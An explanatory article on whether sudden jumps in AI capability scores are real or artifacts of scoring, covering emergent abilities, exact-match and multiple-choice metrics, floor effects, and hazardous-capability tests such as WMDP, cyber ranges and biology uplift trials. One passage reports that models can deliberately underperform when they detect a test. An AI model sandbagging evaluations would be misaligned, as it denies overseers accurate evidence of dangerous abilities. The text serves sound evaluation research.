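# Measurement artifacts and real jumps in tests of hazardous AI capabilities

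## What are sudden jumps in ability, and how are hazardous abilities tested?

A sudden jump in ability is an abrupt rise in AI models' scores on a task, where one model fails almost completely and a larger or later one does well. Most of the research concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers can increase the scale of such a model by giving it more parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), training it on more text, or using more computation to train it. Jumps matter to AI safety because the new ability could be hazardous, such as breaking into computer networks or guiding a beginner through work with a dangerous virus.

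An *apparent jump* is any abrupt rise in a reported score. The model may have changed abruptly, or it may have improved steadily without the score showing it. A *real jump* is a rise that stays abrupt when researchers have enough data and use a continuous metric, meaning a score that changes gradually with the model's outputs.

### Emergent abilities

As developers scale up a model, its average error in predicting text falls predictably, following a straight line when plotted against scale on logarithmic axes. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that single skills can behave quite differently. They compare this to weather, where one day is harder to forecast than a seasonal average. Any one task is a tiny part of what a model does, and performance on it can change quickly while overall performance changes slowly.

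Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models", so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend from smaller models. Performance stays near chance until models reach a critical scale, then rises well above chance. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), who doubt that these jumps are real, identify two defining features in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*. These are sharpness (the ability seems to go from absent to present at once) and unpredictability (nobody can say beforehand at what scale this will happen). A change can be sharp but predictable, as when water freezes at a known temperature. For dangerous abilities, unpredictability is arguably the worse of the two, since people can prepare for a sharp change if they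 know when to expect it.

The usual example of a sudden jump is arithmetic. OpenAI's *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) presented GPT-3, a family of models in eight sizes. The researchers tested each size on 2,000 three-digit addition problems, gave it some solved examples to imitate, and counted only exact answers as correct.

| Parameters | Share correct | Problems solved, of 2,000 |
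|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.15% | 3 |
| 350 million | 0.45% | 9 |
| 760 million | 0.30% | 6 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.55% | 11 |
| 2.7 billion | 0.75% | 15 |
| 6.7 billion | 0.90% | 18 |
| 13 billion | 8.40% | 168 |
| 175 billion | 80.4% | 1,608 |

The score stayed below 1% across the first six model sizes, even though size increased more than fiftyfold. Extending that trend to 175 billion parameters would have predicted a few per cent at most. But the table has no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so these data cannot show whether the score jumped at some point between those sizes or rose steeply throughout. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) notes that with only five models spread over many orders of magnitude, a smooth but steep curve can look like a break. The test was also scored by exact match, which gives no credit for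 a sum with one wrong digit. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that such scoring rules can make steady improvement look like a jump.

Wei and colleagues stress that an ability does not always appear at the same scale. Better training data may bring it out in a smaller model. On one set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3 improved sharply at 13 billion parameters and Google's LaMDA only at 68 billion. Experts have also guessed wrong about why models fail. Even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suspected that the model's design or the way they had trained it was the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the redesign they had suggested.

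(Complexity scientists use the word "emergence" for something else. To them it means that a system allows a new and shorter description at a higher level, as when fluid dynamics replaces the tracking of single molecules. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, note that this sense requires no abruptness at all, and they object to the looser usage in AI research.)

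### Across sizes, within training, between releases

People speak of a "jump" along three different axes, and arguments easily slide from one to another.

The GPT-3 table shows a jump across model sizes in one family. In such a family, one developer trains several models by much the same method but at different scales, so scale is the first explanation to consider for any difference between them.

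A jump can also happen within a single training run. Researchers save copies of the model during training and test each one. Ganguli and colleagues mention "grokking", an abrupt gain of this sort on small algorithmic tasks. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports a tipping point during training in performance on two large exam-style question sets.

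A sudden jump can also be a difference between one released model and its successor. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best, Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Two releases can differ at once in size, training data, fine-tuning after the main training, and the amount of text they can usefully work through on a problem, and outsiders seldom know all the differences.

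The gap in ability between successive releases matters most to safety testers, who compare each finished model with earlier ones before someone decides what to do with it. Evidence about how ability changes with model size or during training bears on that gap only indirectly. Even if an ability grows smoothly with model size, a developer who goes from 13 to 175 billion parameters in one step will release a much more capable model. A skill may also arrive within a few hours of one training run, but if two successive models both passed that point long before their training ended, comparing the releases will show no abrupt change.

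### Four kinds of test

A hazardous-capability test assesses whether a model could cause serious harm or help someone else cause it. Testers mainly use four kinds, which differ considerably in cost and realism, and also in how testers score the results.

**Question sets** are the cheapest kind of test. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, introduced 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, which experts wrote at a cost of more than $200,000. Publishing a list of dangerous facts would itself be hazardous, so the questions cover knowledge that is closely related to such facts or leads up to them. The score is the share of right answers. Each question has four options, so a model with no relevant knowledge would score about 25% by guessing. In a typical result, from the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), the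 model scored 78.1% (95% confidence interval ±2.3 points) on the 1,273 biology questions and 64.6% (±4.5 points) on the 408 chemistry questions. The chemistry interval is wider mostly because there are fewer questions.

Other question sets are scored much more strictly. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a virology test in which each question has four to ten statements. The model gets credit only if it judges every statement correctly, so a model that knows a fair amount of virology can still score low. Random guessing would earn credit on one in 16 questions with four statements and one in 1,024 questions with ten.

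**Single hacking tasks** test action as well as knowledge. Most are "capture the flag" challenges, a format that comes from competitions among human hackers. The contestant must find a weakness in a system and use it to get a hidden piece of text, the flag (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, 2025). The standard score is pass/fail, so a model that does nine-tenths of the work and then gets stuck fails. *Cybench* (2024) collected 40 such tasks and tested eight models on them. Even with each task broken into guided subtasks, the best model solved only 7 of the 40. When the researchers gave partial credit, counting solved subtasks instead of whole tasks, 58.8% of model-task pairs scored above zero.

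AISI sorts its own challenges by difficulty and averages the success rate over several runs, where a run is one attempt by a model at one task. No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time.

**Cyber ranges** are simulated computer networks in which a model attempts a whole attack, moving from machine to machine. AISI built them because single challenges test skills in isolation, whereas a real attack chains dozens of steps together. The 32-step range in the example above is called "The Last Ones", and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Testers can score a range by how far the model got or by whether it finished. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the 32 steps into nine milestones and gives credit for each one reached, using five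 runs per model. AISI reports both the average number of steps completed and the number of runs that completed all 32.

Two details of the set-up affect what such a score means. One is the token budget, the amount of text that a model may read and write during a run (a token is a word or a piece of one). AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached that limit. The other is that the ranges have no active defenders and there is no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI draws conclusions only about small and weakly defended networks.

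In an **uplift trial**, testers give one group of people an AI model, withhold it from another group, and compare how well the two groups do. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public uplift trial of laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was a yes-or-no measure of whether a participant completed the three core tasks. The researchers also set a milestone within each task beforehand so that they could give partial credit.

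Such trials are slow and expensive, but the case for them is that question sets leave out too much. As Hong and colleagues argue, a high score on a biology benchmark does not show that a beginner can get the expert answer out of the model, let alone follow it at a lab bench.

### Thresholds, and why abruptness would matter

Developers and governments use these tests to make decisions, usually by setting a capability threshold, which is a level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. Several AI companies have published their own thresholds. Gekker and colleagues at Pattern Labs, a company that designs such tests, describe how to set one. The people in charge first settle which decision depends on the test, such as whether to release a model. They then work out who might do harm and how, identify the abilities that would make a critical difference to such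 a person, and decide at what level each ability becomes dangerous. That level can be a test score, a number of software flaws found from a given list, or a comparison with what attackers can already do without the model.

Gekker and colleagues also want experts to be able to agree, after seeing the results, on whether a model has crossed the threshold, because someone has to make a clear-cut decision based on the test. If the test misses a dangerous ability, a dangerous model may be released. A test that is too strict holds back useful models, and people stop trusting it after enough false alarms.

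A developer might test a model, find it well below the threshold, and release it with ordinary safeguards. If abilities grow gradually from one release to the next, the low score is also some evidence about the next model, and there is time to prepare. If abilities arrive abruptly, the score is evidence about little beyond the tested model. The next model could be far over the threshold at its first test, before anyone has built the safeguards it needs. Ganguli and colleagues raised this problem for safety assurance in 2022, noting that their own examples, such as addition, were harmless. Alex Tamkin, a researcher at Anthropic, called for "a science of prediction" in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* for much the same reason.

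The International AI Safety Report 2026 judged that AI systems could not reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks without human help, according to TechInformed's *AI still can’t run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 runs. By May the figure was 6 of 10, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The April result does not strictly contradict the report, since three successes in ten against an undefended network are not reliable attacks. But a tester who counted only finished attacks would have seen no successes from any earlier model, and then three in ten from a single new release.

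Claude Opus 4.6 never finished the range, but it was already completing an average of 16 of the 32 steps. Because the abruptness here is partly due to how the test was scored, a better measure could have shown that a complete attack was getting closer, though perhaps not which release would achieve it.

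## How can steady improvement look like a sudden jump?

A test score is calculated from a model's outputs, and that calculation can turn a smooth curve into a steep one. Schaeffer and colleagues argue this with a short derivation. They imagine a family of models whose errors shrink steadily with size, then work out the scores that different scoring rules would give.

### From loss to exact match

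A language model's loss on a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that it gave to the correct token. A model that gave the correct token a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and one that gave it 0.98 has a loss of 0.02. Schaeffer and colleagues suppose that the loss falls as a power law in the number of parameters, N:

loss = (N/c)^α, where c is positive and α is negative

The constant c sets the scale and α sets the speed. With α = −0.5, for instance, the loss halves each time the model becomes four times as large. The exact form is only an illustration, and another smoothly falling curve would also do. Undoing the logarithm gives p, the chance that the model produces the correct token when it draws tokens at random according to its own probabilities:

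p = exp(−loss)

As the loss sinks towards zero, p climbs smoothly towards 1.

Suppose now that the tester scores an answer of L tokens by exact match. If each token is right with chance p, whatever happens to the others, the chance that all of them are right gives the score:

exact match ≈ p^L

Token edit distance is a gentler measure. It counts the fewest tokens that someone would have to add, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the correct one. If the answer has the right length, this is roughly the number of wrong tokens, so on average:

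token edit distance ≈ L(1 − p)

The table applies both formulas to an answer of five tokens, and adds exact match for an answer of 20.

| Chance of a correct token (p) | Expected wrong tokens, of 5 | Exact match, 5 tokens | Exact match, 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 3% | 0.0001% |
| 0.7 | 1.5 | 17% | 0.08% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 59% | 12% |
| 0.98 | 0.1 | 90% | 67% |

From the first row to the second, the model makes one fewer mistake per five-token answer, and exact match rises by 14 points. From the second row to the third, it again makes one fewer mistake, but exact match rises by 42 points. Correcting one token doesn't raise the score if other tokens in the same answer are still wrong, so early progress has little effect on exact match. The slope of p^L is L × p^(L−1), so for five tokens, one extra percentage point of p adds about 0.3 points to the score when p is 0.5 and about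 3.3 points when p is 0.9.

The effect grows with the length of the answer. The exact-match score for a single token is p, so there is no distortion, but the score for 20 tokens stays near zero until the model gets most of them right. The same arithmetic applies to other tasks in which every step has to succeed, including simulated cyber attacks.

Even for long answers, the formula gives a steep but continuous curve, which can look like a jump if there are large gaps between the sizes of the tested models. Suppose that the loss halves each time model size quadruples, and that the smallest model has a loss of 1 per token. That model would get 0.7% of five-token answers exactly right. Models 4, 16 and 64 times as large would get 8%, 29% and 54%. A researcher who tested only the smallest and largest models would report a jump from 0.7% to 54%. This is why Schaeffer and colleagues list testing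 too few large models as a cause of apparent jumps, along with using test sets too small to distinguish a low success rate from zero.

### The cut-off in multiple-choice grading

Multiple-choice tests need a separate explanation, because the model only has to pick one option, not get a long string of tokens right. The distortion comes from a cut-off in the scoring. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual calculation. The tester rescales the probabilities that the model gives to the options so that they add up to 1, and treats the most probable option as the model's answer. The question scores 1 if that option is correct and 0 if it is not.

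With two options, the cut-off is at 0.5. The score stays at 0 while the probability of the correct option rises from 0.30 to 0.49. At 0.51 the score becomes 1, and it stays there however much the probability rises. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, gives a general version in which a hidden quantity grows slowly with scale and the score depends only on whether that quantity has passed a threshold.

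With more options, the cut-off also depends on how the model divides probability among the wrong answers. In an example from Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, a model gives the correct option of four a probability of 0.4. If it splits the remaining 0.6 evenly, each wrong option gets 0.2 and the model scores 1. If it puts all 0.6 on one wrong option, it scores 0, even though its confidence in the right answer is the same.

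The **Brier score** avoids the cut-off by using the probabilities themselves. Glenn Brier proposed it in 1950 for judging weather forecasts. For each option, the tester subtracts the model's probability from 1 if the option is correct and from 0 if it is wrong, squares the difference, and adds up the squares:

Brier score = Σ (outcome − probability)²

A perfect answer scores 0, and complete confidence in a wrong option scores 2. In the four-option example, the model that spreads the remaining probability evenly over the wrong options scores 0.48, and the one that favours a single wrong option scores 0.72. For questions with only two outcomes, Schaeffer and colleagues use a simpler version, the square of 1 minus the probability of the correct outcome. When that probability rises from 0.49 to 0.51, this score falls only from 0.26 to 0.24, while the multiple-choice grade rises from 0 to 1.

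Steps on individual questions produce a jump in the whole test's score only if many of the questions pass the cut-off at about the same model size. In the derivation every question has the same p, so they all flip together. If the questions in a real test differ in difficulty, a model family will pass the cut-off on some at a small size and on others at a large one, and average accuracy will climb gradually.

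### Rescoring the same answers

If the scoring rule causes a jump, the jump should vanish when researchers score the same answers by another rule. Schaeffer and colleagues tried this with GPT-3 and its fine-tuned version, InstructGPT. They had models of four sizes multiply two two-digit numbers and add two four-digit numbers, with two solved examples each time. The jump appeared for answers of four or five digits when they were scored by exact match, but the same answers improved smoothly with model size when scored by token edit distance. Since the answers were identical, only the scoring could explain the difference between the curves.

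The derivation also predicts what should happen as answers get longer. Exact match should shrink by a roughly constant factor with each added token, while the number of errors should grow by a roughly constant amount. Both patterns appeared for lengths from one to five. This is a harder test than the change of metric, since the derivation could have got the shape wrong. (With more test problems, even the small models did better than chance on exact match.)

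The researchers then examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language-model tests contributed by many research groups. They reasoned that a real change in a model should show up under any reasonable metric, whereas artifacts should cluster under particular ones. They searched for jumps with an existing "emergence score", which divides the total change across model sizes by the typical change from one size to the next. A high score means most of the change came in a few large steps. At most 5 of the 39 metrics in use showed possible jumps. A high score doesn't prove a jump, so they also examined a list of emergent abilities labelled by hand by Jason Wei, the lead author of the original paper on the subject. Those abilities appeared under 4 of the 39 metrics, with more than 92% under just two, multiple-choice grade and exact match.

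The 92% is suggestive but hard to interpret without knowing how many BIG-Bench tasks use those two metrics. If nine in ten tasks did, about nine in ten jumps would fall under them even if scoring had no effect. Schaeffer and colleagues partly answer this by noting that BIG-Bench often applies several metrics to one task, so the jumps could have appeared under other metrics but did not. They also warn that with at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about ten model families, there are tens of thousands of combinations, and some will resemble a jump by chance.

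The outputs of Google's LaMDA were available through BIG-Bench, which allowed a more direct check. The researchers picked tasks on which LaMDA showed a jump under multiple-choice grading. When they rescored those tasks with the Brier score, the jumps disappeared.

Finally, they created jumps on purpose in image-processing networks, where they knew of no earlier reports of abrupt abilities. One experiment used small autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then try to rebuild it. The average error of the rebuilt images fell smoothly as the networks grew. They then scored the networks by the share of images with an error below a chosen cut-off, and for some cut-offs this score rose sharply at a certain network size. In another experiment, transformers (the type of network behind most language models) learned to classify handwritten characters. Accuracy on single characters rose gradually,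 but a score that required every character in a short sequence to be right jumped. A third experiment produced a similar jump with handwritten digits and an older type of network.

### How well do the assumptions hold?

**Independent errors.** The formula p^L assumes that a mistake on one token has no bearing on the next. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that this is untrue, and they describe a constant error rate per token as "empirically false". When errors cluster in the same answers, the formula underestimates the exact-match score. For a model with p = 0.7 and five-token answers, it predicts 17%. If each answer were instead either all right or all wrong, the model would score 70%, and exact match would rise as smoothly as p. A mixture of easy and hard problems has a similar but milder effect. If p is 0.9 on half the problems and 0.5 on the other half, the average is still 0.7, but exact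 match is 31%.

Tests on newer models confirm that the formula is too simple. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 about 200,000 prompts across eight repetitive tasks, such as reversing lists and multiplying long numbers. The independence formula fitted the results poorly, and their analysis suggests that errors on different tokens are correlated. They propose that small inaccuracies build up as the model processes a long text, until they pass a threshold and produce a wrong token. Accuracy then stays close to 100% on short tasks and falls on longer ones. An equation with two fitted numbers for each model and prompt described nearly all their data well. They varied the length of the task but did not compare a family of models of increasing size, so their result corrects the derivation's treatment of task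 length more than its treatment of model growth.

Raju and Netrapalli's equation failed completely only on Gemini 2.5 Pro's results for ordinary addition. They suspect that the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths, and the equation fit well again when the prompt specified a method. If models can switch methods as problems get longer, they may also switch as they get larger, and the derivation does not account for such a change.

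*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) objects to treating all tokens alike. If every token had a 1% error rate, a 100-token answer would be fully correct only 37% of the time (0.99^100). The paper argues that a few key tokens account for most of the risk of error. If only ten of the 100 tokens had a 1% error rate and the others had almost none, about 90% of answers would be correct (0.99^10). The exponent is effectively the number of difficult tokens, which may be much smaller than the length of the answer.

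Exact-match scoring therefore still exaggerates late progress unless errors coincide completely, but often by less than p^L implies. Answer length alone doesn't determine the size of the distortion.

The derivation assumes that loss falls smoothly on the particular task. This matters more than the independence assumption because it comes close to assuming the conclusion. The well-established power laws describe average loss, and individual skills need not follow the average, as Ganguli and colleagues pointed out. Zhao describes a simple theory in which a model learns many separate skills, common ones first and rare ones later. The model learns each skill abruptly, but each reduces the total loss only slightly, so the total falls smoothly. Schaeffer and colleagues also mention this theory and call it a very interesting hypothesis.

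In 2022, Wei and colleagues had already compared loss with the usual scores on six BIG-Bench tasks where LaMDA's scores jumped. On all six, the loss improved among smaller models whose scores were still close to chance. That supports the measurement explanation, since the models were getting better before their scores rose. But on the three tasks that required a written answer, the loss curve also bent at the model size where the score took off. All-or-nothing scoring cannot produce that bend, because loss has no cut-off. The evidence from the three multiple-choice tasks is less clear, and one of them had only 32 questions.

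The same researchers tried partial credit on three written-answer tasks, using all the metrics that BIG-Bench provides, and the jumps remained under every one. This is weaker evidence for real jumps than it seems, because a metric that gives partial credit can still distort steady improvement. Some of those metrics, such as BLEU and ROUGE, score an answer by the word sequences it shares with a reference text. Schaeffer and colleagues show in simulations that both can fall sharply when the error rate per token rises only slightly. The basic form of BLEU gives zero to an answer that shares no four-word sequence with the reference, however many single words match.

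The GPT-3 scores for three-digit addition allow a rough check. If we assume that each sum has three digits and that the model gets each digit right independently, its chance of getting one digit right is the cube root of its exact-match score. Random guessing would get a digit right 10% of the time.

| Parameters | Exact match | Implied chance of a correct digit |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.15% | 11% |
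| 6.7 billion | 0.90% | 21% |
| 13 billion | 8.40% | 44% |
| 175 billion | 80.4% | 93% |

Undoing the exact-match rule makes the curve much gentler and reveals some progress among the small models, but a bend remains. A more than fiftyfold increase in size, from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters, raised the implied chance of getting each digit right by only ten percentage points, while the next doubling raised it by 23. The calculation is crude, since many of the sums have four digits and GPT-3 does not read numbers digit by digit. But its assumption that digit errors are independent favours the measurement explanation. If errors cluster, exact match distorts the curve less, and more of the bend must come from the models.

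The rescored arithmetic came from the four models that OpenAI then offered to outside users, which had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. Token edit distance improved across the three smaller models, although they had looked equally poor under exact match. The two largest models differ in size by a factor of 26, and the reported jumps fall in that range. Three-digit addition took off at 13 billion parameters, a size missing from the rescored data, and Wei and colleagues place the jump in four- and five-digit addition at 175 billion. With no rescored model between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, the data cannot show whether performance rose steadily or suddenly in that range.

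### How far the conclusion reaches

The derivation and the image experiments show that a scoring rule can make smooth improvement look like a sudden jump. The rescored answers from GPT-3 and LaMDA make it likely that this happened in some of the best-known cases. This evidence does not show that every jump arises this way. A steep exact-match curve can result from either a smooth or an abrupt rise in p, so we cannot tell which occurred from that curve alone.

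Schaeffer and colleagues later moved towards the narrower claim. In their May 2023 preprint, they wrote that the choice of metric was "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities. In the published version, they call it "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities" and allow that other abilities might genuinely appear abruptly. In both versions, they say that their argument doesn't rule out emergent abilities in language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, likewise concludes that metrics explain some of the reported cases but not all.

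The word "mirage" in the paper's title can also mislead. When exact match rises from 17% to 59%, the model really gets many more complete answers right, and someone who needs complete answers will notice. But under the derivation's assumptions, anyone could have predicted the rise by measuring p in the smaller models and extending its trend.

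## Does a score of zero mean that a model has no ability?

Extending a trend from small models to large ones works only if the test can detect what the small models can do. On a hard test, a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts and a model that never succeeds will probably both score zero. This is a floor effect, where a test is so hard that weak models all get the lowest score even though their abilities differ.

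The height of the floor depends on the test's resolution, which is the smallest success rate, or change in success rate, that the test can detect. Schaeffer and colleagues give the example of flipping a coin. After one flip, the observed share of heads can only be 0 or 1. After two flips it can also be 0.5, and after F flips it moves in steps of 1/F. Similarly, a model that answers 50 questions once each can score 0% or 2% but nothing in between, so the test cannot measure a success rate much below 2%.

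### What a row of failures rules out

Suppose that a model succeeds with probability p on each run, and that the runs are independent. The chance that all n runs fail is (1 − p)^n. If p were 50%, ten failures in a row would happen in only about one test in a thousand, so such a record makes a rate of 50% very implausible. Statisticians usually rule out any rate that would produce the record less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest rate that remains possible at 95% confidence:

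upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Failures in a row, with no success | Highest success rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

For large n the bound is close to 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. Medical researchers use it to estimate how high the risk could be for complications that no patient has yet had. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites Hanley and Lippman-Hand's 1983 warning that seeing no events does not show that the risk is zero. In AI research, *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses the rule to decide which tasks lie beyond a language model. After 128 failed samples, the bound on the model's success rate is about 3/128, or 2.3%. Whether a 2% success rate counts as inability depends on how many attempts someone can make.

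A task that a model has never solved may be solved in later runs. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding model failed all eight of its runs on 83 of 128 programming tasks. A task that it could solve one time in ten would stay unsolved through eight runs 43% of the time. Modified versions of the same agent then made eight more runs at each of the 83 tasks and solved seven of them at least once, with 10 successes in 664 runs. The paper does not credit the modifications, because extra runs alone would produce a few successes. The other 76 tasks stayed unsolved after 16 runs each, but the success rate on any one of them could still be as high as 17%.

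The bound also holds only under the conditions of the test. A model might succeed with better tools or a larger token budget, and it might be failing on purpose. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) notes that models can deliberately underperform when they detect a test. It also proves that, even when failures aren't deliberate, if testers can run only a limited number of independent trials, there is a rate of harmful behaviour below which a score of zero is not informative evidence of safety, however varied the prompts are.

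### How a floor produces a jump

Suppose that the true success rate on a task rises over four releases of a model, and that testers give each release ten runs.

| Release | True success rate | Expected successes in 10 runs | Chance of scoring zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 0.01 | 99% |
| B | 1% | 0.1 | 90% |
| C | 10% | 1 | 35% |
| D | 60% | 6 | 0.01% |

A typical set of results would be 0, 0, 1 and 6 successes. About a third of the time, release C would also score zero, and the ability would seem to appear suddenly in release D. The rise from 10% to 60% is large under any measure, but the test hides the earlier warning, when the success rate grew tenfold from A to B and again from B to C. A continuous metric might reveal that growth, but so would more runs with the same pass/fail scoring. Testers would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing release A succeed at least once.

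Tests of hazardous abilities often use few attempts. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed AISI's 32-step range in 2 of 10 attempts. If its true success rate was 20%, there was an 11% chance that another ten attempts would all fail, which would have given GPT-5.5 the same number of completions as the models that had never finished. At the time, no model had completed AISI's Cooling Tower range, which simulates an industrial control system, so every model had the same score of zero completions there.

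The security company Irregular found a similar floor in its FrontierCyber tests. Its report *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* says that neither GPT-6 Astra nor the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved any "Elite" challenges, so those challenges could not show a difference between the two models, although Astra was clearly stronger elsewhere. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also shows the opposite problem, a ceiling effect. Sol solved only 19 of 197 FrontierCyber challenges but all 22 medium and hard challenges in an easier suite, so that suite could not measure further improvement.

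Irregular counted a challenge as solved if Sol succeeded at least once, so the score depends on the number of attempts. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a challenge on each attempt, the challenge has a 65% chance of counting as solved after ten attempts. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) treats success in any of several runs as an optimistic measure of ability and success in all of them as a pessimistic one.

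Multiple-choice tests have a higher floor because guessing earns 25% on average when each question has four options. A model that knows 4% of the answers and guesses the rest would score about 28%. On a 100-question test, pure guessing does at least that well roughly a quarter of the time, so the score would be weak evidence that the model knows any of the answers. On the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP, guessing would score that high less than 1% of the time.

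### More data for the arithmetic tests

If GPT-3's apparent jumps in arithmetic were partly due to a floor, the small models' scores should rise above zero once researchers test them on enough problems, even under exact match. A model that gets each token right 20% of the time would get only 0.03% of five-token answers fully right, assuming independent errors, so it would be slightly more likely than not to score zero on a test of 2,000 problems.

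Schaeffer and colleagues checked this by generating more problems for the two arithmetic tasks they had rescored. Every GPT-3 model they tested, including the smallest, then scored above chance by exact match. The small models were very bad at arithmetic, but they had some ability.

That weakens the "not present in smaller models" half of the definition of an emergent ability. It is weaker evidence against an abrupt jump, because a curve can be above zero everywhere and still bend sharply. The extra data also came from the same four model sizes, so there was still a wide gap in size between the largest model and the next largest.

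Some scores stay at zero even after many more attempts. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave models up to 10,000 attempts per problem. All eight models in the Pythia family, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, failed every attempt at a set of competitive programming problems. The researchers suspect that Pythia's training data contained too little code. On mathematics problems, however, the Pythia model with 160 million parameters solved 0.27% with one attempt and 57% with 10,000.

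### Sampling until the model succeeds

A fixed number of runs is wasteful for easy items and too small for hard ones. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, therefore let the number vary. Their method, PassUntil, has the model produce a random answer to an item, checks it immediately, and repeats until the model has given r correct answers. If this takes K answers in total, the estimate is:

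success rate ≈ r/K

A model that first succeeds on its 20,000th attempt would have an estimated success rate of 1/20,000, or 0.005%. The researchers set r to 1 or 2 to save computation. They also stopped after 10,000 or 100,000 samples, depending on the test, which limited how low a success rate they could measure.

Estimates of such low rates can be wrong for two reasons. First, the formula gives the rate under which the observed K is most likely, but with r = 1 an early lucky success makes the estimate far too high. For a true rate of 0.1%, the average estimate over many repetitions would be about 0.7%. Requiring more successes reduces this bias. Second, some successes may be false. In a task called Emoji Movie, the model had to name a film from a row of emojis, and some titles were common words, such as "It", that could appear in an answer by accident. Hu and colleagues removed those items,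 on which large and small models did about equally well.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a way to measure rare harmful outputs that takes less compute. Researchers alter a copy of the model so that it produces such outputs more often, sample from the copy, and reweight the results to estimate the original model's rate.

Hu and colleagues wanted to know whether tiny success rates in small models could predict the score of a larger one. They trained two series of models, each with seven sizes from 0.03 billion to 2.4 billion parameters, and forecast the largest from the other six. They assumed that the success rate follows this formula, where N is the number of parameters and c and α are positive constants fitted to the data:

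success rate ≈ exp(−c × N^(−α))

This is the exact-match formula derived earlier, with the answer's length absorbed into c. Taking logarithms twice turns the curve into a straight line, which is easy to extend.

The researchers fitted the formula in two ways, once to the average over the whole test and once to each item separately. Fitting items separately helps because models improve on them at very different times. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the success rate on one problem rose from 0.4% to 80% across the six smaller models. On another, the three smallest models never succeeded and the largest of the six reached only 0.8%. Where an item had too few successes, they also used the model's loss on the correct answer.

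| Test | Actual rate, 2.4 billion parameters | Forecast from whole-test fit | Forecast from item-by-item fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, first series | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval, second series | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Date Understanding | 0.35% | 0.38% | 0.35% |
| Emoji Movie | 0.26% | 0.24% | 0.31% |

The paper's abstract highlights an error of 0.05%, relative to the actual rate, for the first row, which is the best of the four item-by-item forecasts. The forecast for Emoji Movie was 19% too high. Still, the last two rates are so low that an ordinary test, with one run on each of the 40 to 50 items, would most likely have given a score of zero for the large model as well as the small ones. Forecasting these rates to within a fifth is a considerable improvement on a score of zero.

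However, the target model had only 1.6 times as many parameters as the largest model used in the fit. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) examined longer extrapolations with the Pythia models on school mathematics problems. The fitted constants were unstable until the data included models that used at least about a hundredth of the target's training computation.

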